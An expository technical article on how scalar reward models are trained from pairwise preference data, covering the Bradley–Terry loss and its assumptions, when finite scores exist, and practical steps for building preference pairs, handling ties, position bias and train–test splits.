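# Learning scalar reward models from pairwise preferences: building pairs, rescaling scores and what the targets can support

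## Scalar reward models and the comparisons they are trained on

A scalar reward model, or *scorer*, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use scorers in place of human judgement because a training run needs judgements of far more responses than people could read. Most scorers learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model judged one better than the other. The training data contain no correct score for either response, so the scores result from fitting the model to these judgements.

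The approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the policy) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Someone usually has to write the reward as a formula, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers while the policy trained against it. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from another 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Other groups then applied the idea to summarising text, and in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to general instructions.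 They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, trained a scorer on people's rankings of its outputs, and used the score as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The procedure is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes scalar scorers as RLHF's standard reward interface, but criticizes them for compressing very different kinds of preferences into one number. The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgment in words. *RRC* (2026) contrasts the two designs.

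### What is inside a scorer, and what it is for

Most scorers start life as language models. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and trained the rest to output one number. In the usual design, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the new layer is a small linear head that reads the vector at the last token of the response:

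r = w · h + b

Here h is the vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, says reward models usually have between 350 million and 70 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. The same formula also covers a design that needs much less compute, in which an existing embedding model supplies h, its weights stay frozen, and training changes only w and b or a small network in their place.

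The simplest use of a finished scorer is to pick the highest-scoring of several responses that a language model writes to one prompt. *PaTaRM* (2025) evaluates scorers this way, with eight candidates per prompt and a random pick as the baseline. Developers can also use a scorer to filter responses, keeping every one above a cut-off, for instance as data for further training. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to limit how far the policy could exploit the scorer's mistakes. They also used the score to choose among fine-tuned versions of the model and to decide an in-house contest for the opening text that made plain GPT-3 behave best.

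Picking one answer out of eight only requires the reward model to rank them correctly. Applying one cut-off across many prompts, or using the size of the reward in training updates, also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Ratings and comparisons

A judgement is either a *rating*, which is a number given to a single response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, or a *comparison*, which is a verdict on which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Comparisons sometimes include a strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities, then chose one of six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie,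 but they could reject both responses as invalid. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and reduce any strength to a plain "A is better", so ratings are often kept only as metadata.

One reason to prefer comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When such ratings are pooled, a mediocre item rated by a generous annotator can score higher than a better item rated by a strict one. In a comparison, the same person judges both items, so their generosity or strictness largely cancels out. Annotators in that study also agreed more closely with the group's overall ranking when they compared items than when they rated them. Christiano and colleagues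 chose comparisons for a similar reason, having found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

Annotators' agreement on comparisons is hard to measure against their agreement on ratings, because the two have different units. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converts each annotator's ratings into comparisons, using only pairs of items that the annotator had rated differently. Excluding ties should, if anything, have raised agreement on the ratings, but eight participants still agreed more with one another, and worked faster, when they compared items directly.

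AI judges also agree more when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two language models judge six candidate answers in each of 300 situations. When the models scored each answer separately, they agreed on which of two answers was better 74.6% of the time. When they compared each answer with a human reference, in both orders, agreement rose to 87.7%. By a standard formula for the reliability of repeated measurements, separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per answer to match the reliability that comparison reached with 1.6. Two models can agree and both be wrong, but comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings somewhat more often (73%, against 63–69%).

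Comparisons can also pick up differences too small for the rating scale. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons are also easy to collect in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

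Comparisons can still be unreliable. The people who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and matched their own earlier verdicts in 68% of them. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first said "much better", but only 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is expected and suggests that the strength of a preference carries information that a plain "A is better" omits. Some material is also hard to compare. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the examples of code and answers dense with factual claims, where annotators who cannot check the substance may judge the writing style instead.

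### The pairwise loss

For training, a comparison becomes a *preference pair*: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The scorer processes the two responses separately and produces two numbers, r_chosen and r_rejected. Their difference is the *score gap*. The model's probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response is

P = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_chosen) leaves an expression in the score gap alone:

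P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how judges choose that dates from 1952. The loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training adjusts the scorer to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. That is the same as making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the model. Some papers write the loss as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is algebraically identical.

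Suppose the scorer gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.7. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.7) about 2.01, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 3.32 / 5.33, or about 0.62. Applying the sigmoid to the score gap, σ(0.5), gives the same result. The scorer ranks the two responses correctly but without much confidence, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

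The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is σ(gap) − 1, here 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. It is negative, so a wider gap lowers the loss, and gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts. If the two scores were free numbers and the step size were 0.1, one step would move them to about 1.238 and 0.662. The gap would grow to 0.576 and the probability to 0.64. How hard the next step pushes depends on the new gap:

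| Score gap | Probability given to the chosen response | Loss | Derivative, σ(gap) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The push on the scores is strongest when the scorer ranks a pair badly wrong, where the derivative approaches −1. At equal scores it is half its maximum, so Roitman is not quite right to describe it as largest when the two scores are similar. For correctly ordered pairs, the push weakens as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the two scores apart. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores and does not fix their absolute level. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same probability, loss and derivative as any other pair with the same difference.

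A real scorer cannot change each score independently, because all its scores depend on shared weights. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the gradient for the weights as σ(gap) − 1 multiplied by the gradient of the score gap. For the linear head, b cancels and the gap is w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), so the gradient for w is (σ(gap) − 1) times the difference between the two vectors. If the scorer represents two responses almost identically, the update is small even when their order is wrong. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled preference pairs, Xie and colleagues found the closest vectors and the weakest updates in the reasoning pairs, where a single error may separate a good answer from a bad one. Giving more weight to pairs with close vectors improved accuracy on that category by over 5% in some of their runs. The table therefore describes only the part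 of the update that the label controls.

### Regression on ratings

The main alternative to pairwise training is to train the scorer to reproduce a rating y, with the loss (r − y)². Wang and colleagues trained scorers this way on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and reached accuracy close to that of pairwise training on the same responses. The two losses can move a score in opposite directions. Suppose the two responses again score 1.2 and 0.7, and annotators rated them 4 and 3. The pairwise loss lowers the second score, whereas squared error raises both scores until they reach 4 and 3, a gap of 1. Ratings therefore give the scorer a position and a distance, while a plain comparison gives it only an order. How far one can trust that distance depends on how the annotators used the scale.

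### From stored judgement to finished score

Whichever loss a developer picks, the work runs through roughly the same stages:

1. People or AI judges read responses, and the developer stores each verdict as a rating or a comparison, ideally with its strength and the identity of the judge.
2. The developer builds training examples. A comparison gives a preference pair directly. Two ratings of responses to the same prompt give a pair if they differ, or can stay as numbers for regression.
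3. If the loss uses numbers, the developer usually rescales them to a fixed range such as 0 to 1, which means deciding which raw values count as the bottom and the top.
4. The scorer trains on the examples, often in a single pass over the data, because Lambert notes that repeated passes tend to overfit.
5. The developer measures how often the scorer puts new pairs in the recorded order. The scorers of Ouyang and colleagues managed 72.4% for labellers whose judgements they had trained on, about the rate at which those labellers agreed with one another, and 69.6% for labellers they had not.
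6. The developer fixes the zero point that the pairwise loss left open, and sometimes the spread too. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero; Christiano and colleagues set both the mean and the standard deviation.
7. The finished score goes to work in selection, filtering or reinforcement learning.

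## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes and what its scores mean

The Bradley–Terry formula behind the pairwise loss is much older than reward models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength π_i, and

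P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, r_i = log π_i. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds:

P / (1 − P) = π_i / π_j = exp(r_i − r_j)

The score gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 (a probability of 0.73), and a gap of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 (0.90). A trained scorer's gaps can be read this way only if several assumptions about the judges and the data hold.

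### The assumptions

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response to a prompt one fixed score, which does not depend on the judge or on the response it is compared with. Suppose judges compare A with B mainly on accuracy, because B contains an error, but compare A with C mainly on tone, because both are accurate and C is rude. There may be no single score for A that fits both comparisons. The assumption can also fail when judges want different things, or when they favour whichever response they read first.

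The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If two drafts of an essay are identical except for one corrected date, nearly every judge who notices the date will pick the corrected draft, although the improvement is tiny. Judges might split almost evenly between two unrelated essays whose quality differs by the same amount. The difference in quality alone would then not determine the probability.

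The logistic function also fixes how fast the win probability rises with the score gap. If judges click the wrong button in 5% of cases, even a terrible response wins about one comparison in twenty, whereas the logistic curve falls towards zero as the gap grows. However many verdicts a developer collected on one such pair, the odds would settle near 19 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of only 2.9.

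Given the scores, the model treats each verdict as an independent toss of a weighted coin. The 36 comparisons in one person's ranking of nine responses, the format Ouyang and colleagues used, are not independent. If the person misreads one response, all eight comparisons that involve it can go wrong together. A ranking also never contains a cycle, which 36 independent tosses could easily produce.

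The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, because the probabilities that i wins and that j wins add up to 1. Two responses that both give the right answer to a sum should tie, but the judge has to pick one, and the stored pick looks exactly like a real preference. With many verdicts on the same pair, the picks would split evenly and the two scores would come out equal, but preference datasets often hold only one verdict per pair. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists several extensions that allow ties, the oldest from 1967.

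### Where the logistic curve comes from

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) sets out, for preference data, a simple account of how judges choose that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a true value r. A judge perceives that value plus a personal error b, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If g = r_1 − r_2 is the true gap, the judge picks response 1 when g + b_1 > b_2. Each judge's verdict is fixed, so the randomness comes only from which judge is drawn.

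The probability of that event depends on how the errors vary. Suppose they are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. An error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), and its density is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). If the first error equals b, the second must fall below g + b. Averaging over b gives

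P = ∫ e^(−b) exp(−e^(−b)) exp(−e^(−(g+b))) db

and substituting t = e^(−b) leaves

P = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−g))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) = σ(g)

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar account in 1927, with errors from a normal distribution. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so the probability becomes Φ(g / (√2 s)), where s is the standard deviation of each error and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two models usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton and colleagues, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience.

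The size of the judges' errors sets the unit of the scores. If every judge's errors doubled, a true gap of 2 would produce a preference probability of σ(1) = 0.73 instead of σ(2) = 0.88, and the learned gap would be 1. A gap therefore measures a difference in quality relative to how inconsistent the judges are, so gaps learned from careful and careless judges are in different units.

Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, under which removing some options does not change the relative odds of the rest. If judges pick A, B and C as the best of three with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then without C they must pick A over B with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Setting each option's strength π to its probability of being picked from the full set gives the Bradley–Terry formula for every pair. Adding a near-copy of A would break the axiom, because the copy would take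 picks mostly from A and few from B.

### Log-odds add along a chain

Since log-odds are differences between scores, they add:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also prefer B to C at 4 to 1, the model implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. It can therefore never predict that most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good derived the model from the requirement that odds multiply along every chain.

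This requirement is stronger than transitivity. If judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, and A to C with probability 0.85, they rank the three responses consistently. But no three Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce those probabilities, because the model requires about 0.94 for A over C. Thurstone's model requires about 0.95. If judges also prefer C to D with probability 0.8, D has about a 1 in 65 chance of beating A under Bradley–Terry and about a 1 in 170 chance under Thurstone's model. The two models nearly agree on close pairs and diverge on lopsided ones, where it takes a great many verdicts to tell them apart.

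### What the comparisons leave open

The pairwise loss leaves the absolute level of the scores open. In most preference datasets, the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the level can differ from one prompt to the next. Write the score of response y to prompt x as r(x, y), and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. Then

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

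If we add a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, every training probability stays the same, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores and each training pair compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose one scorer gives 2 and 1 to two answers to a cooking question, and 0 and −1 to two answers to a legal question. Another scorer gives the cooking answers the same scores but gives the legal answers 50 and 49. Both fit the comparisons equally well, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether the cooking answers are better than the legal ones.

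A dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 such constants undetermined, one per prompt. A trained reward model still returns definite scores because its starting weights and the parameters shared across prompts settle the constants, but no comparison in the data supports those values. Statisticians who rate a single pool of items have only one constant to fix, and they do it by convention, such as making the scores add up to zero. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would show how the constants differ, and Sun and colleagues experiment with such comparisons.

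The data do determine the size of a gap between scores. Doubling every score would turn a probability of 0.73 into 0.88, which the data would contradict. But the data fix large gaps much less precisely than small ones. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so an error of 0.01 in the probability moves the gap by 0.04 when p is 0.5, but by about 0.5 when p is 0.98. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on top of fixed embeddings recovers the true gaps as comparisons accumulate, provided that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true score varies smoothly with the embedding. Their error bound contains the same factor, 1 / (p(1 − p)), so it also loosens as preferences approach certainty.

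### When finite scores exist

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, and sometimes no finite scores do. Take three responses and draw an arrow from winner to loser for each verdict:

A → B, B → C, A → C

Suppose A beat B and C once each, and B beat C once. Raising A's score makes its two wins more probable and no verdict less probable, so its best-fitting score is infinitely far above the others. C has never won, so its best-fitting score is infinitely far below. If C then beats A once, raising A's score still makes A's wins more probable, but it makes C's win less probable. The two effects balance at scores of about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. If C had beaten B instead, A would still be undefeated and its lead would still be infinite.

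Lester Ford proved in 1957 that, in general, finite scores exist and are unique up to an added constant exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition as being able to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. This condition also fails when two groups of items are never compared with each other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that no amount of data from within the groups can then rank one group's items against the other's.

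Bong and Rinaldo also show how to predict, before collecting any verdicts, whether Ford's condition is likely to hold. Their test uses the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which grows when the planned comparisons link the items well and shrinks when the contests are lopsided. If this eigenvalue is at least 2 log d / n, for d items and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d, which is 2% for 10,000 items. For data that fail the condition, Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a graph procedure that completes the analysis even though some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1.

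If every response had its own free score, reward-model data would almost never meet Ford's condition. Sun and colleagues contrast this data with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons and no winning response ever loses. Training free scores on such data would widen the score gap in every pair without limit.

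In practice, a scorer computes all its scores from shared weights. This can keep the gaps between scores from growing without limit, because a feature that raises the score of one winner may also raise the score of a loser in another pair. But if some setting of the linear head puts every training pair in the recorded order, multiplying its weights by ten widens every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss. The size of the gaps then depends on when training stops, and a gap of 6 is not evidence that judges would prefer the chosen response 400 times out of 401.

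### What training recovers when the assumptions fail

Most theory about the model starts by supposing that true scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a random training example has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. For each pair of responses, the data then determine one preference probability, the share of their comparisons that y wins:

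ω(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a set of scores can reproduce all these probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of y against y′, and h plays the part of the strength π, so the score is log h. A judge who always gives the same verdict on a pair fails this condition, because the odds are then infinite. If the compared pairs never form a closed loop, on the other hand, any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy it, since one can set the scores link by link to match each pair. Only a loop such as A–B–C–A can contradict the model. Where each response appears in a single pair, the verdicts cannot test the condition at all, unless one also assumes that the scores depend on features that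 responses share.

One way of building data satisfies the condition automatically. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from a distribution p₊(y | x) and, independently, the rejected response from another distribution p₋(y | x). The score is then

r(x, y) = log (p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

up to a constant for each prompt. If a response makes up 6% of the chosen and 2% of the rejected, its score is log 3, or 1.10. If another makes up 1% of the chosen and 4% of the rejected, its score is log 0.25, or −1.39. The gap of 2.48 corresponds to odds of 12 to 1, which are also the odds in the data: 6% × 4% against 1% × 2%.

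The score here measures how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, which may not reflect its quality. If the chosen responses come from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak one, the ideal scorer detects which model wrote the text. Phrases typical of the strong model will raise the score whether or not readers like them.

The model holds if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, but it can also hold when they are not. Developers often sample two responses from one language model and ask a judge to choose. The chosen and rejected responses then depend on each other, because whether a response wins depends on its rival, but suitable scores still exist if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. As a converse, Pukdee and colleagues prove only that whenever scores fit, some independent distribution would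 have produced the same preference probabilities. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The two drafts of an essay with one corrected date are such a pair.

When no scores fit, training finds the closest probabilities that some set of scores can produce. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true probability ω and a predicted probability q it is

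D(ω ‖ q) = ω log(ω / q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω) / (1 − q))

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The proof groups together all the verdicts on one pair. Their average loss is −ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q), where q is σ of the score gap. This splits into D(ω ‖ q) and a remainder, the entropy of ω, which depends only on how divided the judges are. The scorer cannot affect the remainder. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family.

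Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8 and A to C with probability 0.85, and compare each pair equally often. The best-fitting score gaps are then log 3 between A and B and log 3 between B and C, which give probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. Each is wrong by 0.05, and more data would not remove the error. The model still ranks the three responses correctly and matches the expected number of wins for each. For A, 0.8 + 0.85 equals 0.75 + 0.90. If the developer collected more comparisons of A with C, the fit would improve for that pair and worsen for the others. With unlimited data and pairs that link all the responses, the choice of pairs affects the fitted gaps only when the model's assumptions fail, as they do here.

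Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data, with 16 items and known scores between −1 and 1. In one version the verdicts followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the experimenters shifted the preference probabilities around loops of three items, much as in the example above, so that no scores fitted but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They then trained a small neural network on each version:

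| Training pairs | Score error, model holds | Score error, model fails | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target in both versions, but with the shifted probabilities an average error of about 0.066 remained at the largest sample size. Not all of this error is permanent, because it was still falling slowly and a network trained on data that obeyed the model was also off by 0.028. The test was also easy, because the experimenters chose shifts that left the best scores unchanged. Judges who depart from the model in other ways would change the scores too.

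### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a scorer used to pick good responses only has to rank them correctly, even if the probabilities it implies are wrong. They call this property *order consistency*, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true score has it. They replace the logistic curve with the weaker assumption that the chance of a judge picking the better response is at least one half and rises with the true gap. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model are both special cases. If judges are right more than half the time on every pair, the ranking that agrees with them most often is the true one.

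Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this argument, so the support for order consistency comes from the argument and from experiments. In some cases, the theorem guarantees that a scorer orders even 70% of pairs correctly only if the scorer agrees with 99.5% of the judges' verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another far less often than that, so no scorer could meet the requirement on such data.

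If only the order matters, the paired loss is optional. Sun and colleagues split each preference pair into two examples, label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and train an ordinary classifier, using its log-odds as the score. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a random opponent. In the three-response example, A wins 82.5% of its comparisons, so the classifier would score A, B and C at 1.55, 0 and −1.55, where Bradley–Terry gives 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The order is the same but the gaps differ. When the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the two methods have the same ideal gaps, because the log-odds of a perfect classifier are then exactly log p₊/p₋.

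Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry scorers with classifiers, using small models on top of embeddings and responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets. Each trained scorer picked the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model, which also supplied the training labels, graded the picks. With 40,000 labelled pairs, the Bradley–Terry scorers did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers held up better as the error rate rose towards 38%. The label noise followed a logistic curve in the golden score, so the labels always fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and the classifiers' advantage cannot come from a failure of its assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the paper, suggests that matching probabilities is harder than ranking, which is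 a likelier reason. Picking the best of 500 also uses only the order of the scores, so the experiment could not reward accurate gaps between them.

If the scores are used only to choose among responses to the same prompt, it is enough that they rank those responses correctly. Order consistency, as Sun and colleagues define it, also requires the correct order between responses to different prompts. Same-prompt comparisons cannot establish the order across prompts under the Bradley–Terry loss, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the loss.

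The size of the gaps between scores also matters when an algorithm averages them. Suppose one policy always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C score 1.10, 0 and −1.10, both policies have an average score of 0. Replacing each score with its exponential keeps the order the same but changes the scores to 3, 1 and 0.33. The mixed policy now averages 1.67, while the policy that always gives B averages 1. With no other constraint, maximizing the average score would lead to giving A every time under either set of scores. But when training penalizes drift from the starting model, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, higher scores are weighed against drift, so the size of the gaps affects how far the policy moves.

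## From stored judgements to preference pairs

Stored judgements are rarely in the form the pairwise loss needs. A typical record holds a prompt, one or two responses, a verdict and the judge's identity, and several judges may have rated the same response. The developer has to turn these records into preference pairs, and how they do so determines which comparisons the scorer learns from.

### The conversion step by step

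The developer first groups the records by prompt. Near-identical prompts should count as one. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening passage.

The next step is to merge repeated judgements so that each response has one rating or each compared pair has one label. If three judges rate a response 8, 8 and 2, the mean is 6 and the median is 8, so a single careless rating affects the median less. For comparisons, the developer can take a majority vote or keep the share of votes, so a 3–2 vote for A becomes either "A is better" or a soft label of 0.6.

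The result of a narrow majority can depend on who votes. If five people split 3–2, three of the ten possible panels of three drawn from them would reverse the result. A 4–1 majority holds in every panel of three or four. Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, asked five people to compare pairs of machine-written drama scripts and recorded a preference only if at least four agreed. Of the 135 pairs, 21 fell short, and Zhang and Su kept these in a separate set with all their votes.

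If the judgements are ratings, the developer then needs a tie rule, which sets how far apart two ratings must be before one response counts as better. Each remaining pair gets an orientation: the higher-rated response becomes the chosen one. Suppose a judge rates four responses to one prompt on a scale of 1 to 10, giving A 9, B and C 7 each, and D 5. Three common rules produce these pairs:

| Pair | Rating gap | All pairs | Gap of at least 2 | Best against worst |
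|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| A over C | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| A over D | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| B over D | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| C over D | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| B and C | 0 | tie | no | no |

The first two rules give the same five pairs here because no two ratings differ by exactly 1. If the judge had given B an 8, "all pairs" would produce six pairs and "gap of at least 2" only four, because it would drop A over B and B over C. "Best against worst" produces one pair either way and leaves out B and C. Keeping only such extreme pairs also changes the trained scorer's scores.

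Judges may favour a response because of its position, so stored comparisons need a check for position bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour the response they read last. If half of each pair's annotators had seen the responses in the opposite order, the data could distinguish between these explanations.

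With an AI judge, the developer can request each verdict twice, once in each order. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, did this with four small open models, using each to pick which of two passages better answered a search query. The models' verdicts changed with the order in 24–45% of pairs. When both orders gave the same verdict, it was right 85–93% of the time. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would have missed most of the contradictions, because in about three quarters of the contradictory pairs the model gave its verdict a probability above 95% in both orders.

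Yu and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties. If the judge also reports probabilities, the developer can average them. For example, if the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second, the two verdicts contradict each other, but the average of 0.6 still slightly favours A.

### Rankings and the train–test split

A ranking of K responses produces K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine produces 36. These pairs are far from independent, because many of them follow from the others. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits.

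Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and their scorer overfitted in a single pass. A response ranked among K could appear in K − 1 separate updates, so one pass could train the scorer on the same text eight times when K was nine. They then put all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element and averaged their losses. Each response went through the model only once per pass, and the averaging kept a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The scorer stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on held-out data improved considerably.

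Dependent pairs can also contaminate the test set. Suppose a developer assigns each of the five pairs in the example to the test set with probability 0.2. If A over D is assigned there, the chance that the other four pairs are too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Each of those four contains A or D, so the scorer would almost always have trained on at least one of the two texts, and a correct answer might only show that it had memorised that text.

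The developer should therefore split the data by prompt before forming any pairs, so that all responses to a prompt stay in the same set. Sometimes the data needs a coarser split. Ouyang and colleagues split by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. Zhang and Su split by drama series, since episodes of one series share characters and plot.

### What ratings lose

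HelpSteer2-Preference includes both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so it shows what happens when pairs are derived from ratings. The two kinds of judgement mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But about 27% of pairs had equal ratings, and annotators still had consistent preferences in 45.5% of those. Deriving pairs from ratings would lose these preferences, which cover about 12% of all pairs. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found pairs derived from ratings "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry scorers, though they give no figures. They suspect that people who rate responses one by one have different expectations from people who compare them.

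AI judges also produce many ties when they rate responses separately. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve models rated each response in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same rating in 42.5% of pairs. A ten-point scale cut ties to 27.1% and increased the share of pairs in the correct order, but it also increased the share in the wrong order from 7.4% to 11.7%.

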